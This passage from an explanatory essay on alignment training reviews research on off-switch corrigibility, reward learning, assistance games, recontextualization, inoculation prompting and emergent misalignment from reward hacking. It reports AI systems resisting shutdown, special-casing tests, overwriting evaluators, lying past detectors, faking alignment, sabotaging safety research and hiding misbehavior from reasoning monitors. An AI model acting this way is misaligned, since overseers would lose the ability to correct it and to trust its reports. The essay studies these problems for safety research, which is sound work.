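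Real users make mistakes. If this user approves 90% of harmless edits and 10% of harmful ones, proposing is worth 6.8, which is still better than acting at once. But if the assistant becomes 99% sure the edit is harmless, acting at once is worth 9.7 and proposing 8.9, so it stops asking. The two options are equally good when it is about 95% sure. An assistant that is entirely certain of $U$ will defer only to a person who never makes mistakes.

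An assistant can be right to act without a person's permission. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and say that it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. Their analysis assumed that the assistant's beliefs follow a bell-shaped distribution and that people make one simple kind of error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops both assumptions and finds that the assistant's choice of whether to defer depends on just five statistics, whatever its beliefs and however irrational the person is. In either analysis, an assistant that learns enough about the person may conclude that it no longer needs permission.

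That is fine only if its confidence is justified. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), where CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, gives an example in which it isn't. A risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to the person, depending on a hidden preference. A safe action is worth 1. One assistant in ten has a plus sign where its code should have a minus, so it counts the −50 as 54.

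The faulty assistant takes the risky action whatever the person tells it, because it calculates that both possible values, 2 and 54, are greater than 1. In 5% of cases, the assistant is faulty and the action is worth −50, which subtracts 2.5 from the average payoff. The person gains at most 2 in every other case, so the average is negative whatever the person does. Adding an off switch doesn't change this. When the person orders a shutdown, the faulty assistant may correctly infer which preference the person has, but its formula still assigns a higher value to carrying on.

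The assistant was uncertain about the hidden preference but not about the formula that gave it meaning, so no instruction could expose the error. If the programmers instead hard-code obedience to the shutdown order, the person can get 1 from a sound assistant and 0 from a faulty one, which averages 0.9. But if the faulty assistant can find a way around the switch, it takes it, and the average is negative again. Giving the assistant a large reward for shutting down would make even a sound one shut down immediately. Carey therefore wants a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, in an assistant with no reason to remove it. Carey thinks such a system could be described within this framework, but doesn't give an example.

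The theorems about deference require the assistant's model of the person to be right, but an off switch is most useful when that model is wrong.

### Means that look like ends

Praise also mixes what people want with what they believe will lead to it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) begins with Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes vegetables better, her assistant should cook them more often, but if she is eating them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream.

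A three-state example shows how serious a small confusion can be. The payoff is 0 in the ordinary state, −1 per step in a stepping-stone state, and a large amount $M$ in the goal state. After reaching the goal, the agent has to return to the ordinary state and wait a long time before it can try again.

Suppose $M$ is 100 and the wait averages 100 steps. Repeatedly going to the goal earns a little under 1 per step. Suppose also that the learned reward for being on the stepping stone is 5, because people approve of getting there. An agent that maximizes the learned reward will stay on the stepping stone forever, since that earns 5 per step instead of about 1. Its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of confusion, however slight, produces this result if $M$ is large enough and the wait is long enough.

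Ordinary reward learning can mistake what a person expects for what the person wants. Marklund and colleagues model a person who compares two courses of events by adding what each has delivered so far to what the person expects to follow. The usual method assumes that the person counts only what has been delivered so far. When the comparisons cover single steps, the method learns the person's expectations and treats them as the reward.

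Something like this has happened in practice. In a 2018 study, agents learned to play Atari games from learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there because the learned reward was high for going up. Marklund and colleagues also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. It learns that good therapists get patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, so it keeps having them do that and never moves on to the longer periods that would cure them. They say their definition of confusion is probably too strict to hold exactly in real settings.

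The assistant helping with the broken program could make the same mistake. A user who is pleased when it narrows down the cause of the crash wants the program repaired, but an assistant that treated the user's pleasure as the goal might keep narrowing down causes. An assistance game avoids this only if the assistant's model of the person includes the person's beliefs about which steps lead to what they want. Marklund and colleagues suspect that separating means from ends perfectly may be too difficult, and in their three-state world, a nearly perfect separation may not be good enough.

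### Learning while helping

Training with a reward model usually involves first estimating what people want and then optimizing for that estimate. In an assistance game, the two happen together. Suppose a user is equally likely to want a quick patch or a thorough repair. The right choice has a payoff of 10 and the wrong one 0. An assistant that has to act on a fixed estimate gets 5 on average. If the assistant can ask, and asking lowers the payoff by 1, it gets 9. It can also start with work that serves both goals, such as reproducing the crash, and ask when the two require different work.

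*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) compares the two approaches. It shows that once we fix how the person behaves, finding the best assistant is equivalent to solving a partially observable Markov decision process, a well-studied planning problem in which part of the state is hidden. Here the hidden part includes the person's goal, so the best assistant tries to learn the goal exactly when the information is worth the effort.

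Assistance games are hard to solve, and until recently researchers had solved only tiny ones, typically with ten or fewer possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) scaled them up to a simplified version of the building game Minecraft. The person sees the plan of a house but the assistant doesn't, and there are more than $10^{400}$ possible plans. Both get 1 point for each correct change to a block and lose 1 for each wrong change, whoever makes it.

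Ordinary reinforcement learning with PPO largely failed. The assistant mostly guessed wrong early in training, so it learned to build almost nothing. Its best version contributed 7% of the house, and part of that small improvement came from rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this reward could be dangerous, since it may encourage the assistant to stop the person from building.

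AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess:

1. A neural network looks at everything that has happened so far and estimates which block belongs in each place.
2. It also predicts what the person will do next.
3. A search tries out possible moves against these predictions.
4. Training improves the predictions and teaches the network to choose the moves that the search favored.

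They compared it with two other assistants that learned by imitation, each working with a simulated person:

| Assistant | Simulated person's building actions | Share of the house that the assistant built |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Trained to predict what a builder does next | 240 | 2.3% |
| The same, then trained to imitate a human assistant | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

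Sixteen study participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, against 1.7 for the assistant that imitated a human and 4.0 for an expert human player. With its help, they needed significantly fewer actions than when building alone. AssistanceZero had learned to treat a correction as evidence about the plan, and participants were impressed that when they broke one or two wrong blocks, it broke other wrong ones itself.

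The study didn't include an assistant trained on approval, because a single move, such as a step to the left, is hard to judge on its own. The study is therefore stronger evidence that large assistance games can be solved than that they work better than feedback training.

The experiment also shows that the quality of the assistant depends heavily on the model of the person used in training. Two of the simulated people were near-optimal builders trained by reinforcement learning, and they finished 96–97% of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42%. Training with these two produced the worst assistants, and training with simulated people who combined planning with imitation of real players produced the best.

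### Whether the selection argument returns

In the Minecraft experiment, the training program supplied the house plan and counted the correct blocks, so the assistant could gain nothing by impressing anyone. Most requests to a language model have no such plan to check the response against.

Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how the method might extend to language models. One model plays a user with a written task, the assistant talks to it, and another model that can read the task judges whether the assistant completed it. If the assistant fools the simulated user, the judge still gives it a low score. For programming, the judge could be a set of tests the user can't see, so the assistant has a reason to look for bugs the user would miss.

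This removes the reward for fooling the user, which caused much of the harm in the experiments with human raters. But the judge is also an evaluator, so the argument that training selects for whatever an evaluator approves of still applies.

Training might also not preserve the assistant's inference, since the scores don't show whether a network infers what the user wants or what the judge expects. AssistanceZero has a separate goal predictor, which developers can inspect. But when Laidlaw and colleagues removed the search after training and let the network choose moves directly, it did just as well, so it no longer needed to plan explicitly with its estimate of the goal.

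Whether the selection argument returns therefore depends on how the assistant comes by its estimate of the goal:

| Source of the estimate | Can pleasing an evaluator raise the score? | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A network trained on a judge's scores | Yes | The judge's errors, as with any evaluator |
| A network trained on goals that the training program set and can check | No | Real people and goals may differ from the simulated ones |
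| A network trained to predict what people will do | No, if its predictions don't influence them | It learns what people do or say, which may differ from what they want |
| A fixed calculation with a hand-written model of people | No | The model may be wrong, as in Carey's example |

Training on goals that the program can check works well for tasks like building a house to a plan, but much less well for advice, where nobody can write down in advance what would count as success. Prediction gives an assistant accurate knowledge of behavior, but inferring people's wishes from their behavior still requires normative assumptions, so in practice prediction would have to be combined with something like the hand-written model.

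Scores influence even a hand-written model of how raters err if developers use them to choose it. Suppose developers try several models and keep the one whose assistant gets the most praise. In the flattery example, an assistant whose model accounted for flattery would get praise for 60% of its drafts, and one whose model treated flattered praise as sincere would get it for 92.5%, so the developers would keep the second model.

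## Training signals that depend on reasons or context as well as outcomes

Given the same praise, an assistant learns to flatter if it takes the praise at face value, but not if it knows how flattery affects raters. So what a model learns depends on more than the score. Some researchers therefore keep the evaluator's judgments, including the mistaken ones, and change the conditions under which the model learns from them. Others have the evaluator judge the model's reasoning as well as its results.

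### Swapping the prompt before the update

In the perfect-labels experiment, a model cheated more after it wrote honest programs under a prompt that encouraged cheating and then trained on them without that prompt. Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2025), in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, reverse the contrast:

1. The training program adds an instruction that discourages the misbehavior, such as "be honest to the user", and the model writes its outputs.
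2. The evaluator scores them as usual.
3. The program swaps the instruction for a more permissive one, such as "lie to the user", and updates the weights as though the model had been answering that.
4. The cycle repeats throughout training.

Either prompt can be neutral, as long as the one in step 3 permits more than the one in step 1. If $x_c$ is the careful prompt and $x_p$ the permissive one, the basic update becomes

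$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,\bigl(R(x,y) - b\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x_p), \qquad y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_c)$$

The score $R$ is the same as before. But if a lie scores well, the model learns to lie when told to, and if an honest answer scores well, it learns to be honest even when told to lie.

Suppose the assistant falsely reports success on 10% of failed repairs under the careful prompt, 20% with no instruction and 60% under the permissive prompt. The evaluator always prefers a false report, and developers train the assistant to imitate the best of three outputs. With ordinary training, 49% of the selected reports are false, so the rate with no instruction rises from 20% toward 49%. With recontextualization, the outputs are written under the careful prompt, and 27% of the selected reports are false. The assistant is then trained to imitate them under the permissive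 prompt, which lowers its rate there from 60% toward 27%. If half of that change (in log-odds) carries over to prompts with no instruction, the rate there falls from 20% to about 11%.

Recontextualization makes honest outputs more common before selection, but it doesn't stop selection for lies. The evaluator in this example still favors them, and a stronger preference would outweigh the gain in honesty. If developers picked the highest-rated of nine outputs, 61% of the selected reports would be false, and training would push the rate up again.

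### What recontextualization achieved and what it cost

Azarbal and colleagues tried the method where the training signal was known to reward the wrong thing. The figures are approximate.

| Task | What scored well | Ordinary training | Recontextualization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that came with a crude measure of success, such as keywords or length | Gaming the measure | Gaming increased | Gaming fell by 0.3 on a 10-point scale |
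| Programming problems where one of three tests was wrong | Passing all three tests | Up to 33% of solutions special-cased the wrong test | 11% did, and over 53% were correct |
| Emails checked by a lie detector that caught 70% of lies | Lies that the detector missed | Deception rose by up to 49 points | Deception fell by 2 points |
| Conversations that invited flattery | Quality and sycophancy together | More sycophancy | Less sycophancy at similar quality |

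The conference version of the paper (2026) adds a task in which models could overwrite the function that evaluated their code, and reports that the method kept them from learning to do so.

The lie-detector task shows most clearly the problem the method has to overcome. An undetected lie scored 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. A lie with a 70% chance of detection would average −0.1, so training should have clearly favored honesty. This arithmetic is rough, because the researchers used the scores to train a reward model. Still, deception rose sharply, which suggests that ordinary training found the kinds of lie the detector tended to miss. Recontextualized models reached a higher true reward than ordinarily trained ones in this task. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model could also prevent deception, but it limited the model's other gains.

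Part of the benefit may not depend on what the prompts mean. With the reinforcement learning algorithm in this task, training the model on outputs it wouldn't have written for that prompt also limits how far the weights move, and even random instructions could help. The meaning still mattered in this task, and irrelevant prompts didn't work at all in the task with crude measures.

The main drawback is that the model may learn to ignore instructions. At the start of the lie-detector task, only 25% of its outputs were deceptive, yet one version of the method told it to lie in every training prompt. The model's score on a standard test of following instructions began at about 68% and fell to about 65% after ordinary training, but to about 51% with one recontextualized version. In the sycophancy task, recontextualization lowered the score by 2–3 points compared with ordinary training, and in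 the task with crude measures the differences were small.

Recontextualization is also a worse choice when the evaluator is good. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, ordinary training cut deception from 11.2% to 4.4%, while recontextualization cut it only to 6.0% and also produced a lower true reward. Developers often don't know whether their evaluator is good. They don't need to predict the misbehavior precisely, though, because a general instruction to overfit to the evaluation criteria worked better than one describing the particular cheat.

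A commenter suggested a less favorable explanation, that the model learns it can get away with misbehaving when the prompt encourages it, and behaves well otherwise only because it sees no such encouragement. Azarbal and colleagues replied that they had also tested their models under prompts encouraging misbehavior, and that the method's reduction in gaming relative to ordinary training was largest there. Under such a prompt on the programming task, over 60% of solutions used special-casing after ordinary training, compared with less than 35% after recontextualization. This answers the commenter's explanation well, but it doesn't identify the motive that replaced the old one.

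Recontextualization also needs a model that behaves better when asked to, because it can only spread a disposition that the model already shows under careful instructions. An assistant that wants approval, and knows that the evaluator rewards good news, might report success even under the prompt "be honest to the user". There would then be few honest reports to train on after the prompt is swapped. The late snapshot of o3 showed a similar problem when it sometimes followed the note promising reward even though its prompt described this as unwanted.

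### Asking for the misbehavior in advance

*Inoculation prompting* works on a similar principle but doesn't need a careful prompt. Developers ask for the misbehavior during training and leave the request out afterwards. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested this on fixed sets of example answers. Where the examples contained programs that passed only the visible test, the researchers added an instruction to write code that works on that test and fails on everything else.

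A simplified calculation shows why this might help. Suppose one parameter sets the log-odds of cheating, and the model is trained to imitate a cheating answer. The gradient on that parameter is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of cheating under the training prompt. If the model cheats 2% of the time without instructions, $1-p$ is 0.98. If an instruction raises cheating to 95%, $1-p$ is 0.05, so the gradient is about 20 times smaller because the model already does what the example shows.

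That would explain a rule of thumb that Wichers and colleagues found. In four of five cases, prompts that drew out more misbehavior before training tended to prevent more of it after training, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. The rule failed for a model that had never learned to follow instructions, because none of the prompts made it cheat. Two of them still protected it against misbehavior after training, so the calculation can't be the full explanation.

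They tried four kinds of misbehavior:

- **Cheating on tests.** A 7-billion-parameter model trained only on cheating programs produced more correct solutions and cheated less when it trained with an inoculation prompt. With two of the four prompts it did better than before training. Unrelated instructions, such as not writing C#, worked much worse.
- **A misleading pattern.** In a set of restaurant reviews, every review that mentioned ambiance had a high rating. Telling the model to rate such reviews higher during training made it rely on the pattern less afterwards, and the best prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy.
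- **Sycophancy.** In a set of mathematics questions, the user's proposed answer was always right, which taught the model to agree with wrong ones too. Most prompts asserting that the user was correct reduced this, but "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".
- **Abuse.** Four of five prompts made a model trained on persuasive but insulting Reddit replies less abusive.

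Inoculation did not significantly reduce performance on clean data, although in one setting it reduced the ability to follow instructions. Two of the six models became more willing to misbehave when asked. Early experiments also suggested that the protection weakens with longer training. Developers still have to know which misbehavior to name.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared inoculation with ordinary fixes to training. The models solved arithmetic puzzles in a program, and they could edit both the program and the test that checked it. A stronger OpenAI model wrote the example solutions and cheated in about 1.2% of them. After learning from those examples and then training by reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter model cheated on 96% of the puzzles.

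With inoculation, the model rarely cheated once the instruction was removed, but its real success rate dropped early in training and only partly recovered. Removing the cheating examples beforehand worked best, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly. Penalizing detected tampering also preserved real ability better than inoculation did. Both alternatives depend on recognizing cheating, which was easy here because it always involved editing a file. So inoculation looks most useful where nobody can reliably tell good outputs from bad ones.

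### How far reward hacking spreads

In November 2025 Anthropic published a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which inoculation had a different purpose. The researchers used planted documents to teach a model ways to cheat, and trained it by reinforcement learning in coding environments from Anthropic's real training. The model learned to cheat. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), it also pretended to be aligned, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety research, none of which the coding tasks rewarded. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to broad misconduct *emergent misalignment*.

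*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that Anthropic's researchers found three remedies: preventing the cheating, using varied safety training, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The third cut the spread of misconduct by 75 to 90%, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), and Anthropic has begun to use it in training Claude. Safety training on chat-like prompts alone removed the misconduct from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent.

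Unlike in the experiments by Wichers and colleagues, the model both generated its outputs and trained on them under the permissive prompt. It still learned to cheat, but the prompt changed what cheating led to.

| Method | Prompt while the model writes | Prompt during the update | Intended result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation on fixed examples | None (the answers already exist) | Asks for the misbehavior | Less of that misbehavior |
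| Inoculation in reinforcement learning | Permits it | Permits it | No spread to other misconduct |
| Recontextualization | Discourages it, or neutral | More permissive | Less of that misbehavior |

Anthropic's explanation is that models learn from their pretraining text to associate cheating with bad character, and that permitting cheating in the prompt breaks the association. Bayes' rule illustrates the idea. Suppose a dishonest assistant would cheat on half of its tasks and an honest one on 1%. Each unauthorized cheat then multiplies the odds of dishonesty by 50. If the prompt says that cheating is fine, perhaps 90% of dishonest assistants cheat and 80% of honest ones, so each cheat multiplies the odds by only about 1.1. I chose these numbers for illustration, and gradient descent need not work this way, but on this account the behavior that training rewards serves as evidence about what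 kind of assistant the model is.

If so, developers might plant the belief that cheating is acceptable before training starts. Jose and Stastny tried this by training Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents they wrote, which described reward hacking as a way for developers to find and patch weaknesses. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged, and approved more of its own cheating. But when it learned to cheat through reinforcement learning, it became more misaligned than a model that hadn't read the documents. Its runs scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined measure of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other model. An inoculation prompt during training, by contrast, kept misalignment close to that of models that never learned to cheat.

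Jose and Stastny think the documents could add an association but not override an existing one. In support, they found that documents linking reward hacking to a preference for consequentialist ethics made the model more consequentialist once it learned to cheat. They used one model, one environment and far less text than pretraining uses, so a bigger effort might override one. Still, the model's statements about cheating predicted poorly how learning to cheat would change it.

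The UK AI Security Institute's replication is less encouraging. Golechha, Black and Bloom got several open models to cheat consistently, but broader misalignment appeared only in some models and runs. The prompt asking for hacks produced the most misalignment on average, the opposite of Anthropic's result. They agreed with a reader that the rates were too low and the error bars too wide to say much about inoculation. Jose and Stastny's success shows that Anthropic's result can hold outside Anthropic, though evidently not in every case.

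### When the old prompt comes back

Inoculation makes misbehavior conditional on an instruction, so the instruction may bring it back. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers written in the persona of Adolf Hitler, under the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a prompt, the inoculated models almost never called themselves Hitler, while models trained without inoculation did so 31% of the time. With the training prompt restored, the inoculated models did so nearly 100% of the time. The rate was also substantial under "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters". The results varied a lot between runs, and far fewer prompts triggered the persona in models trained with a different inoculation prompt.

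They also trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a prompt calling it a malicious, evil assistant. Afterwards, unlike the original model, it gave harmful answers on unrelated topics when given harmless prompts such as "You are a truthful assistant". A developer who tested the model only with ordinary questions would have missed this.

Anthropic's method is closer to two conditions that reduced the problem. In one, the model trained on answers it had written itself under the same prompt. On a set of deliberately wrong trivia answers, this lowered the rate of misaligned replies under the restored prompt from 21.6% to 11.6%, and removed them under similar and opposite prompts. In the other, the training data included the model's reasoning, which lowered the rate from 6.3% to 3.1% in a different model. Neither condition removed the trigger entirely, and these were small experiments without reinforcement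 learning.

Anthropic's researchers also tried rewriting the prompts of finished episodes, then training the model to imitate those episodes. The model still misbehaved, especially when acting as an agent. Recontextualization may have the same problem because it also changes the prompt after the output is written, although it normally starts with outputs written under more careful instructions.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests a way to repair an inoculated model. The method collects the model's answers without the inoculation prompt, then trains it to give the same answers with the prompt. This is close to applying recontextualization after inoculation, and it too can only spread good behavior that the model already shows in some context.

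The selection argument therefore still applies to inoculation, because training still rewards cheating and the cheating remains in the model. Developers rely on how the model generalizes to prompts that training didn't score, and earlier sections showed that the scores don't determine this. The method works when the model has a decent character to fall back on and treats the permission as a reason for its behavior. An approval-seeking assistant would treat the same permission as a hint about the grader and keep looking for hints afterwards.

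### Scoring the steps

In *step-by-step supervision*, the evaluator scores each step of a solution as well as, or instead of, the result. One of the wrong solutions that fooled Wang's judge went wrong only in its last sum. To be fooled by it, a judge that marked each line separately would have had to approve that sum. For the broken program, the evaluator could check whether the assistant ever started the program, and mark down a claim of success that no earlier step supports.

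Scoring each step uses information that a single verdict discards. Two assistants that write the same correct program get the same score for the result, but the one that planned to special-case a test can get a lower score for its plan. This directly addresses the problem in the perfect-labels experiment. It also partly meets Christiano's wish for a separate rating of each internal decision, to the extent that the decisions appear in writing.

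The judge of steps is still an evaluator. Suppose it misses 10% of faulty steps. A solution with three independent faults gets through 0.1% of the time, but a solution with one fault gets through 10% of the time, and a policy can raise these rates by learning which faults the judge misses. If the judge also wrongly rejects 1% of sound steps, it will find fault with 18% of perfect 20-step solutions, and so favor short, conventional ones. Step scores help when each step is much easier to judge than the whole, as in arithmetic, but they help less when every step looks reasonable and the fault is something the model left out.

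The reasoning steps a model writes may not be the ones that produced its answer. Training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning can also teach it to hide its misbehavior.

### Rewarding thoughts

Byrnes wants rewards to depend on what an AI is thinking, beyond the reasoning it writes down. He argues that rewards based only on behavior can't distinguish an AI that dislikes lying from one that dislikes getting caught. A reward that also depended on the AI's thoughts could in principle tell them apart, because the two think differently even when they act alike. That would make it possible during training to separate the three assistants with identical scores, without relying on the model to have good motives already.

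The earlier scores for false reports, 1 if undetected and −4 if detected, show how much this might add. Suppose a thought-reader detects the intention to deceive 25% of the time, including in the evaluator's blind spot. A lie there scores $1 - 5 \times 0.25 = -0.25$ on average, so honesty scores best although nobody can check the program. The thought-reader doesn't have to be accurate, but the assistant must not be able to predict its mistakes or cause them at will.

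A reader of Byrnes's essay objected that an AI trained with a thought-based reward could also learn to "follow the rules unless you can get away with it", because it could get away with breaking them by faking the internal signs of sincerity. The reader thought such rewards would still improve on purely behavioral ones, but said they leave developers hoping that the AI will stick to the simpler lesson of following the rules even once it understands itself well enough to fool the thought-reader.

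Byrnes partly agreed. He said that his pessimistic argument applies to some rewards that depend on thoughts, such as a drive for curiosity, and that he still had to work out whether and how it fails for others. It is easy to see why the argument applies to curiosity, which rewards an internal state unrelated to honesty. The man who takes pride in his honesty is a more promising case because the reward responds to the plan itself, but in an AI that reward would have to keep working as the AI learned to steer its own thoughts.

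The lie-detector task comes close to testing this, because the detector was a classifier that read a model's internal activity. But the detector only labeled example answers. A reward model trained on those labels then scored the policy's text, so no policy in that experiment was rewarded based on its own internal activity.
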